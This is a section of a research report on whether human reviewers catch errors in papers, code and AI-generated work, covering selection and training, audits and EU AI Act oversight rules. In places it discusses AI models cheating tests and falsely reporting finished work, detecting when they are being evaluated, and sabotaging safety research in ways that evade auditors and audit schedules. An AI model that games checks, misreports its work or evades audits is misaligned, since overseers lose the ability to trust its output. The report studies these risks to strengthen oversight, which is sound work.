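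## Do the same limits appear when people check text, code and research?

Most of the evidence on experience, selection and training comes from face-matching studies. Studies of people who check research papers, code and AI-drafted medical messages mostly find similar limits. These reviewers miss many of the flaws that researchers plant, and neither seniority nor a short course makes much difference. The main exception is that people who often use AI to write are very good at recognising AI text, though that isn't the same as finding its mistakes.

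### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals send papers to outside experts, called peer reviewers, who look for weaknesses and advise the editor on whether to publish. Their job resembles checking AI-written research because they read long, polished reports and seldom find out later what they missed.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Some had to sign their reports, some didn't know who had written the paper, and one group didn't know it was taking part in a study. None of these conditions reliably changed how many weaknesses the reviewers found. People who sign a report have more reason to be careful, so lack of effort doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

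Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, and reported it in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They disguised three published papers, each about a randomised trial, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, covers 607 reviewers. Before any training, these reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

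Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how the trial had assigned people to its groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting the paper spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss some errors, including those about the context of the study.

These figures may understate the reviewers' ability. Some probably stopped once they had found enough of the nine serious faults to justify rejecting the paper, which was reasonable. The reviewers were also unpaid, and the subject was often outside their expertise. However, those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67), so the later averages come from a better group.

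A bigger limitation is that neither experiment included a sound paper. The researchers could measure hits but not false alarms, so nobody can calculate the reviewers' sensitivity (d′).

### Planted bugs in code

Programmers usually check one another's changes before the code goes into use, a practice called code review. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with two planted defects. One caused problems only in an unusual case, and the other was a missing "break", the instruction that tells a program to stop and move on. Twenty-six people found both defects, 50 found one and 30 found neither.

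Of the 76 people who found something, about two-thirds missed the other defect. This problem doesn't arise in face matching, where people make only one decision about each pair. A reviewer who finds one bug may send the code back, check that the author has fixed that bug and approve the rest.

The order of the files also affected whether people found the unusual-case defect, though it didn't reliably affect whether they found the missing "break". When the researchers asked participants whether file order had influenced them, their answers didn't match what had happened. People who match faces are similarly poor at judging what affects their accuracy.

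People can miss security flaws even when they are looking for them. Thirty developers were hired to check a small web application with seven known security holes, and none found all seven. In another experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that didn't properly check the input it received. They were much more likely to notice the flaw when the code made a familiar kind of attack visible. When it didn't, many still missed the flaw after a prompt and a second look. The line in the file-access example that lets in accounts with a certain prefix would also be hard to spot because it doesn't resemble a textbook attack.

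### Does experience help here?

Journals have better data on experience than passport offices do, because some editors score every review. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal with editors' scores for 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank, formal training in statistics or in appraising research, and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Working at a university hospital and having finished training less than ten years earlier did, but only weakly. All the reviewer characteristics together predicted review quality with an area under the curve of 0.52 or 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50.

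This result needs careful interpretation because the journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, which left less variation to predict. The scores also measured the quality of the whole review, and an editor who doesn't know about an error can't mark a reviewer down for missing it.

Earlier studies described by Callaham and Tercier mostly agree. At the BMJ, youth and training in statistics or epidemiology predicted better reviews but explained only 2% of the variation, and the time reviewers spent didn't predict quality. One study by Evans found a much stronger pattern, though seniority was no advantage there either. A reviewer who was under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor and didn't know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics.

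Callaham and McCulloch followed the same reviewers over time, which the passport and notary studies didn't do. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *That Certain Age* (2011), they analysed nearly 15,000 reviews that 1,500 people wrote between 1994 and 2008, and found that the reviewers' performance declined slightly. Editors may have become stricter, or reviewers may have put in less effort as the job became routine. But if practice made people much better at reviewing, a study of this size should have shown it.

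There is less evidence on code, and it is less consistent. Among the 30 developers who looked for security holes, those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. But in the experiment with 146 people, detection was related to how often they reviewed code and how much they thought about security when writing it. Recent, frequent practice may be more useful than years in the profession, especially since programmers often do find out about ordinary bugs.

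Every peer reviewer in these studies was already qualified to read a medical paper. The results suggest that among qualified people, the more senior ones aren't better at finding errors. They don't suggest that people without medical knowledge could review the papers.

### Some reviewers find more than others

As with matching faces, some people are consistently better than others at reviewing papers. Callaham and colleagues (1998) studied 395 reviewers at a medical journal and found that editors' scores for different reviews by the same person had a correlation of 0.44. They also sent out a fictitious paper with known flaws, which 124 people reviewed. Those with higher average scores found more of the flaws (a correlation of 0.53), and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones.

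That correlation is slightly higher than those between standard face tests and the passport task. So an editor's record of past work can predict who will catch errors about as well as a face test predicts who will catch lookalikes. Reviewers' harshness, measured by how often they recommended acceptance, had little relation to how many flaws they could find.

The code-review experiment seems at first to contradict this. Of the 106 people, 26 found both defects, close to the 25 or so expected if finding one were unrelated to finding the other. The correlation between the two is only about 0.06.

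But a single bug, like a single pair of faces, is a very noisy measure of a person. If any two items on a test have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between two versions of the test with n items each is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.06, scores on one two-bug test would correlate at only about 0.11 with scores on another. With 40 bugs per test, the correlation would be about 0.72, making the test as reliable as many face tests. The estimate of 0.06 is very uncertain because it comes from only 106 people and the changing file order may have affected it. People may therefore differ greatly in skill, but the experiment shows that one or two planted bugs are too few to detect those differences.

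Developers also seem to differ in how readily they report security holes. Those who reported more of the real ones also tended to report more false ones. Face matchers show a similar trade-off.

### What a day's training adds

After the first paper, the BMJ trial randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a package to study at home, or no training. The training covered what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

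| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, people who had been trained found almost one more error than those who had not. On the third, the difference was about half an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for people's first scores and the number of comparisons. They concluded that the benefit had not lasted.

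However, the table shows that both groups found more errors on the third paper than on the second. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. They may have learned from two rounds of practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find without training.

In *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined ten trials and reported that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. These figures aren't independent support, because they come from a single trial and closely match the BMJ results for the third paper. Cochrane's estimate of the gain ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 errors, so a small lasting benefit is likely. Even the best group missed more than 60% of the major errors.

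Trained reviewers also rejected the second paper more often (92% with the study package and 84% with the workshop, compared with 76% with no training). All three papers in the trial should have been rejected, so we can't tell whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. Lessons on AI-generated faces have had both effects.

About four in five trainees expected their reviews to improve, and trainees in face matching are similarly optimistic. The study package raised review quality by 0.29 on the editors' five-point scale, and the workshop raised it by less. The researchers had decided in advance that a gain of 0.4 would matter to an editor.

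Mentoring and email reminders have done no better. One medical journal paired 24 new reviewers with senior mentors, but their reviews were no better than those of 22 new reviewers without mentors. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check papers against a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were.

All these methods resemble the general courses for face matchers. None of the trials of peer reviewers tested a lesson on proven signs, like the face-matching lesson on ears and facial marks.

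### Doctors who check AI drafts

Some doctors now answer patients' messages by editing an AI-written draft. Biro and colleagues tested how well this works in a 2025 simulation, which PCMedProject describes in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors.

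That is a miss rate of 65% to 75%, close to the roughly 70% in the peer-review experiments. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the doctors had advantages over the peer reviewers, because the messages were much shorter than a research paper and came from the doctors' own field. Evidently, people who know a subject don't always use that knowledge when they are given a plausible draft.

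Doctors' notes are a more encouraging example. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking probably works better here because the task is easier. A doctor who was in the room knows what was said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

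The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Code reviewers have this problem whenever the flaw is a missing security check. To notice the omission, they have to know what the code should contain before they read it.

Programmers may also give AI-written code less scrutiny than it needs. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers trusted such code too much, skipped critical review and rated it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. It also cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks. At that rate, ordinary security flaws would be common, so low prevalence wouldn't explain why reviewers miss them.

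### People who can recognise AI text

People who often use ChatGPT for writing have learned a great deal from experience about recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI. Half were written by AI, and each was paired with a human article of the same title, so people could not use the topic to tell them apart.

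| | Rarely or never use AI to write | Often use AI to write |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 |
| AI articles recognised | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles called AI | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′, calculated from these averages) | about 0.1 | about 3.2 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The first group was barely better than guessing but almost as confident as the second. In a later test on 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong about only one. Nobody had trained these five users or told them which answers were right.

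Nine people is a very small sample, and the researchers looked for frequent users only after one of their first five participants, who edited AI text every day, scored almost perfectly. The four people they then recruited are therefore the fairer test, and they scored nearly as well.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph knows who wrote the result, so after a few months they have seen many correctly labelled examples. Passport officers never get these, which would explain why experience helps frequent chatbot users but not them. The frequent users had also learned better signs. They knew which words AI overuses and that people make more grammatical mistakes, whereas the inexperienced group treated any fancy word as evidence of AI and assumed that correct grammar meant a human author.

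Their skill didn't always carry over to a newer model. One of the five recognised 93% of articles by GPT-4o even after paraphrasing, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers had o1-pro imitate human writing, this person recognised none of its articles. The other four coped, so the failure didn't show in the majority vote. An organisation that relied on one expert might not notice when that person's knowledge went out of date.

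Recognising AI text is also much easier than finding an error in it. Signs of authorship appear throughout the article, while an error may be in a single number, as in the Wellington report. Reviewers of AI work normally know that AI wrote it, so they don't need to work out who wrote it.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience recognised between 98.6% and 100% of a chatbot's 70 answers about medicines as AI-written, with the beginner missing only one. The chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long as the doctors', which must have helped. But recognising an answer as AI-written did not show whether it was correct, and two other researchers had to read the answers separately to look for errors.

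Still, Russell and colleagues' result raises the possibility that people who use an AI system every day, and find out when it was wrong, might learn its typical mistakes as well as its style. Nobody seems to have tested this properly.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

All the planted errors described so far were made by people. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that errors in AI-generated research will be harder for reviewers to find than errors in human research, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. They focus on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

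Bowkis and colleagues begin their argument by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies, has no such test, and experts may disagree. People judge reliably on some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but on others they make systematic errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research depends heavily on tasks of this last kind.

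Two features of AI make checking harder still. First, AI may make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The paper's example is an agent that designs a test of whether a model is secretly scheming, then names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it can detect the test. Renaming the file easily fixes this, but only if a reviewer thinks to check the name.

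Second, developers train AI on human approval. If people approve work that contains a certain kind of error, training won't remove that error and may even encourage it. An invented example shows how this changes what reviewers see. Suppose an AI system makes 70 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones:

| | Before training | After training removes every type of error caught |
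|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 70 | 14 |
| Subtle errors | 30 | 27 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 59% | 34% |
| Errors left after review | 41 | about 27 |

The reviewers are as skilled as before, but their catch rate has fallen by almost half because most of the remaining errors are ones they can't see. Passport officers have the same problem when they check lists of lookalikes produced by software.

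The last row complicates the argument because the finished work contains fewer errors despite the lower catch rate. For the result to be worse overall, training would also have to create new errors that look convincing, or people would have to trust the work more than its quality justified. Bowkis and colleagues worry about both.

They add that AI can produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers will be under pressure to hurry. Agents trained the same way will also tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers by copies of one model might all rest on the same false assumption, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent teams.

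The paper argues this but doesn't test it on reviewers. It cites evidence that models sometimes present bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29% of the time. But the paper also acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training reviewers carefully as one way to improve human judgement, but think it probably won't be enough. The BMJ trial's results support this view for short training courses, but the trial didn't test selection.

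### What a test can settle

Doubts about AI work are easier to resolve when the work can be tested rather than just looked at. A programmer who doubts a line of code can often check it in a few minutes without troubling anybody, whereas a passport officer who doubts a genuine traveller has no quick way to resolve the doubt, and the traveller suffers for it. Code reviewers can therefore reasonably follow up much weaker suspicions than passport officers can, which should make them less likely to let rare flaws through.

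But the reviewer still has to think of the right test. In the file-access example, if only three reviewers in ten would try an account name with the odd prefix, only three in ten will catch the flaw, however conclusive the test is. Looking things up didn't help participants in Recchia and colleagues' study beat the AI, though an expert might have known which step to doubt.

Research is harder to test than code. Repeating an experiment can take weeks, and if the second result differs from the first, that doesn't show which is wrong. For many conclusions, reviewers still have to judge how convincing the report looks.

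Reviewers would probably catch sabotage less often than they catch the errors that researchers plant in papers to test them. The researchers wanted a range of errors that a good reviewer could find. A saboteur would want errors that reviewers miss, and could learn from the same studies which kinds those are. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors with 90 minutes and help from AI did little better than chance at telling deliberately corrupted research projects from honest ones.

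### Which findings carry over

| Finding from face matching | Does it hold for text, code and research? |
|---|---|
| Professionals miss many mismatches | Carries over to papers, code and medical messages |
| Years in the job don't improve accuracy | Carries over to peer review; mixed evidence for code; does not carry over to recognising AI text |
| Some people are consistently better | Carries over to peer review; untested for errors in AI work |
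| People who catch more also raise more false alarms | Probably carries over to code, on the evidence of one small experiment |
| General courses add little | Carries over to peer review; untested for AI work |
| A short lesson on proven signs helps | Untested |
| People misjudge their own performance | Carries over |
| People miss more when flaws are rare | Untested for code and research |
| Combining separate judgements helps | Carries over to fact-checking and recognising AI text; untested for sabotage |
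| People are swayed by an AI's wrong verdict | Carries over to checking facts |

The conclusions about peer review are the best supported, because they rest on randomised trials and thousands of scored reviews. But this evidence comes mainly from medical journals and human-written papers. Applying it to AI-written research therefore requires some extrapolation, though less than applying findings from face matching.

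For sabotage, the most important missing evidence is on how well reviewers catch rare flaws. Every paper in the BMJ trial had nine major errors, every participant in the code-review experiment reviewed code with two bugs, and four of the 18 drafts given to the physicians contained errors. To test rare flaws, researchers would have to give people a long series of code changes, with a serious flaw in perhaps one in a hundred, and let them run the code. These reviewers might do worse than the people in the existing experiments because they had stopped expecting to find anything, or better because they could test whatever looked odd.

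## How could an organisation choose, train and deploy reviewers?

Seniority and course certificates don't show how many flaws a reviewer catches, so an organisation has to measure this to find out. The most direct method is a work-sample test, in which candidates check real AI outputs whose flaws the organisation already knows. The results can guide hiring, show whether a training course worked and help the organisation decide how many people should read each output.

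### Building a work-sample test

The organisation can get flawed test items by collecting AI outputs whose errors came to light later and by planting errors in sound outputs. The collected errors are realistic, but somebody found every one of them, so a test made only from these would leave out the flaws that fool everyone. Planted errors can fill that gap if they aren't too easy to spot.

A good test for reviewers mixes several kinds of flaw, including omissions, and reports a score for each, because some kinds are much easier to catch than others. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. When the figure belonged to another company in the same brief, and so appeared twice, the model corrected it 89% of the time. For other kinds of error, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period,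 it corrected between 44% and 67%. These percentages are weak evidence about people, but a test full of duplicated figures would overstate a human reviewer's ability too.

Sound items need just as much care, because an expert has to confirm that they really are sound. Agreement between several runs of an AI model can't replace the expert. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort about 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer and human coders had given a different one. (The human coders may sometimes have been wrong.)

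Candidates should have to explain what is wrong with each item they flag, so that they get no credit for flagging a flawed item for the wrong reason. If someone flags a supposedly sound item, the organisation should read the explanation before counting it as a false alarm, since the candidate may have found a real flaw that the experts missed.

Dropping the items that experts argue about makes everyone look better. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though its answers were the same.

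About half the items in the selection test should be flawed, which gives equally precise estimates of misses and false alarms. The organisation should score the two separately and give candidates the tools and time they would have in the job. It shouldn't expect reviewers to catch the same share of flaws at work, where flaws are much rarer. The test can rank candidates, but the organisation can measure how much reviewers actually miss by planting flawed items in their daily work.

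The test items also go out of date, because candidates talk to each other and new AI models make new mistakes. In Russell and colleagues' study, one expert at detecting AI text recognised 93% of one model's articles but only 17% of a newer model's. The organisation could replace perhaps a third of the items whenever it adopts a new model and keep the rest, so that it can compare new scores with old ones.

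### How long should the test be?

Luck affects scores less on a longer test. The table shows the reliability (the correlation to expect between scores on two versions of the test) for different numbers of flawed items, n. As with the earlier estimates for two and 40 planted bugs, it is calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), and a very rough correlation between items of r = 0.06. The table assumes that the test has as many sound items as flawed ones and that each item takes ten minutes.

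| Flawed items | Reliability of the hit rate | Length of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 20 | 0.56 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 | 0.72 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 80 | 0.84 | 26 hours 40 minutes |

Lengthening the test increases the benefit of selection even more slowly than it increases reliability, because a test's correlation with job performance is proportional to the square root of its reliability. Going from 20 flawed items to 80 would increase the expected gain by only about 22%. For most organisations, 40 flawed and 40 sound items are probably enough, and shorter items would make the test less of a burden.

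Splitting the test into two halves, a week or more apart, also shows whether scores are stable. If the halves have a correlation of 0.56, the same formula gives the reliability of the whole test:

2 × 0.56 / (1 + 0.56) ≈ 0.72

This check needs many candidates. With only 20, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Even a two-day test measures one person's ability only roughly. Someone who catches half of all flaws on average will usually score between 35% and 65% on 40 flawed items. Someone who wrongly flags 5% of sound items will flag two out of 40 on average, but about one time in eight will flag none. The organisation can use such scores to turn away the weakest candidates and choose a group that is better on average, but a ten-point gap between two people is only weak evidence that one is better than the other.

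### Training reviewers and keeping them sharp

An organisation can find out whether a lesson works if it has two equally difficult versions of the test. It would test everyone, teach a randomly chosen half, test everyone again with the other version and then teach the rest. The most promising lesson is a short one on the signs that separate flawed items from sound ones in the organisation's own data, with practice and feedback for the weakest reviewers.

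Reviewers can also get worse on the job. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", a term the psychologist Bainbridge used in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. A programmer who only approves AI-written code may slowly lose the knowledge that made them a good reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers to recognise the signs of fatigue, rotating them between jobs and giving them ways to keep up their skills. A software company could have its reviewers write some code without AI every week. It should also let them review what they know best, since even experts rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, for example in a programming language new to them.

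These proposals are sensible but unproven. An organisation could test them by comparing hit rates on seeded items early and late in a shift, or before and after a rotation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of these systems must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

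These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that count as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

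Many reviewers will never come under these rules, because the work they check doesn't come from a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk.

A broader duty on "AI literacy" already applies to all providers and deployers, but the 2026 amendment weakened it. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

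None of these provisions requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers can detect errors. Article 26 doesn't define "necessary competence" or mention tests, and it lets deployers decide how to organise oversight. A regulator could still ask for evidence of competence, and test results would be better evidence than a certificate.

Yorke studied 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they leave organisations important choices about how to carry out and evaluate human review. A UK testing framework comes closer than the Act to requiring evidence about reviewers. It recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot invented facts, bias and off-topic answers. It also suggests, as an illustration, that a system might pass if reviewers accept more than 80% of a sample of its outputs. That pass mark means little unless somebody has tested the reviewers. If 30% of a system's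 outputs were flawed and reviewers missed half of those, they would accept about 85% of the outputs and the system would pass.

The AI Act's rule on automation bias has a similar weakness. The Act asks providers to make overseers aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 law article, points out that this requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

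The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes picking out a face in a crowd. Under Article 14, a deployer can't act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so any one of them can stop a wrong identification, as under the one-flag rule. But the requirement doesn't apply to policing, border control, migration or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The police and passport staff in the face-matching studies work in these fields.

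More detailed standards may follow. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards on subjects including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute listed a draft European standard on transparency and human oversight as a new project (ISS, 2026). That draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, so it may not settle how a deployer should choose its reviewers.

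### A staffing example

Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 outputs a week, of which 50 are flawed, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each output. An ordinary reviewer catches 50% of the flaws and a selected reviewer catches 60%, and both wrongly flag 5% of the sound outputs. These figures are assumptions, and real reviewers might well catch fewer flaws when flaws are this rare.

| | Flaws found, out of 50 | False alarms | Reading hours |
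|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reader per output | 25 | about 500 | 1,667 |
| One selected reader | 30 | about 500 | 1,667 |
| Two selected readers, unrelated errors | 42 | about 970 | 3,333 |
| Two selected readers, partly shared errors | 36 | about 730 | 3,333 |

In the last two rows, the organisation investigates an output if either reader flags it. When the readers' errors are unrelated, both miss a flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84%. Real readers will share some blind spots. If each misses a flaw with probability m, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss it with probability

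m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both readers miss a flaw is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. The pair then catches 72% of the flaws, and the second reader adds six flaws a week instead of the twelve expected if their misses were independent. The same correlation reduces the pair's false alarms, because the readers flag more of the same sound outputs. The value of 0.5 is another assumption, and an organisation can replace it with a measured value by giving pairs of reviewers the same seeded items.

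Selection could find five more flaws without any extra reading, but the organisation would have to find about 42 full-time reviewers to cover the 1,667 hours a week. By the selection-gain formula, with a spread of ten points, a ten-point gain requires something like taking the top tenth of candidates on a test that correlates 0.60 with job performance, which would mean testing more than 400 people. If the organisation could only take the top half, using a test as good as the standard face tests, the gain would be 3.4 points, or fewer than two extra flaws a week. If two people read everything, the organisation would need 84 reviewers and would have to be less selective.

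A second reading of only the riskiest outputs takes much less time. Suppose a risk score places 30 of the 50 flaws among the top 2,000 outputs. The first reader misses about 12 of these, and a second reader whose errors are unrelated to the first reader's catches about seven of them in 333 hours. The organisation should send a fixed share of outputs for a second reading rather than use a fixed score as the cut-off. In Yorke's experiment, a single cut-off would have sent from 0.9% to 41.0% of the outputs to people, depending on how the researcher had set up the same AI model. Part of this variation probably came from the way Yorke extracted the scores. In the staffing example, the number of second readings would range from 90 to 4,100 a week.

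### When is checking worth the time?

Checking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. In Lijo's experiment, a full check took 27 minutes and found every error, and each missed error meant a loss of 600 minutes. A full check was therefore worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

Human reviewers miss some flaws and raise false alarms, so it is easier to work out how many hours they spend for each flaw they find. The following figures continue the staffing example and allow ten minutes to look into each false alarm:

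| Use of reviewers' time | Hours per additional flaw found |
|---|---|
| One selected reader on everything | 58 |
| Second reader on the riskiest fifth | 48 |
| Second reader on everything, unrelated errors | 145 |
| Second reader on everything, partly shared errors | 284 |

If a missed flaw typically takes 80 hours to fix, the organisation should have one person read everything and a second person read the riskiest fifth. Having the second person read everything would make sense only if a missed flaw caused several weeks of work. A security hole could easily do that, but most errors in an internal memo wouldn't, so it's better to do the calculation separately for each kind of work.

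Reviewers can also vary how long they spend on an item. Lijo models this with a formula from the theory of search, in which the chance of finding a flaw within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The number κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. If a share q of outputs is flawed, the first minute of checking finds a flaw with probability of roughly q/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the cost of a missed flaw and R is the cost of repairing it now. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q is above

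q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is about 0.85%.

A reviewer who follows this reasoning keeps checking until the chance that a flaw remains has fallen to q†, and then stops. They would spend about 12 minutes on outputs that are flawed 10% of the time and about 4 minutes on outputs that are flawed 2% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of the outputs would still be flawed afterwards. In this model, a more accurate AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work any better until its error rate falls below the threshold. Making flaws quicker to find does improve the finished work, since halving κ halves the share of flaws that get through. (The model ignores false alarms and assumes that each output has at most one flaw that matters.)

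This is a good argument for automatic tests. If ten of the 50 weekly flaws were of one recurring kind, and a programmer could write a test for it in 20 hours, the test would take two hours of work per flaw in its first week and almost none after that. But a test finds only what its author thought of. In the file-access example, a program could compare every existing account's access before and after the change. It would catch the bad line only if an account with the odd prefix already existed, so a saboteur could evade it by creating the account later.

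Reading a random sample takes no less reading per flaw found than reading everything. A reviewer who reads 500 of the 10,000 outputs will find one or two of the 50 flaws. A sample is useful because it shows how common flaws are and what kinds occur, which helps the organisation decide where to add tests and reviewers.

An audit can also show that review is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below q†, an organisation needs to audit about 3/q† outputs and find no flaws. For a threshold of 0.85%, Lijo puts the number at 352, assuming the auditors miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of flaws, the organisation needs nearly 590 clean audits. Even if the true flaw rate is 0.5%, low enough that skipping review would be the right decision, auditors who miss nothing have only about a 17% chance of finding no flaws in 352 outputs.

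Reviewers need to know the AI's measured error rate, because underestimating it can lose more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, with κ = 5, someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes of working time per output but cause a net loss of about 34 minutes once missed flaws are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses about 7 minutes.

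Lijo found a similar effect in the experiment with AI reviewers. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the model was told so, no errors got through. When it was told the figure was 3%, it mostly didn't check at all, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Warning the model not to trust the stated figure didn't reliably help. People may behave differently, but an organisation would be wise to measure the error rate in its own work instead of passing on a supplier's figure, and to record whether reviewers open the source documents.

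These sums work best for ordinary mistakes, which occur at a fairly steady rate. A saboteur can produce sound work until the audits end and then insert a fault, so a run of clean audits is weak evidence against sabotage. Where one deliberate fault could do severe harm, as in code that controls access to private data, it makes sense to keep checking every change even after hundreds of clean ones.
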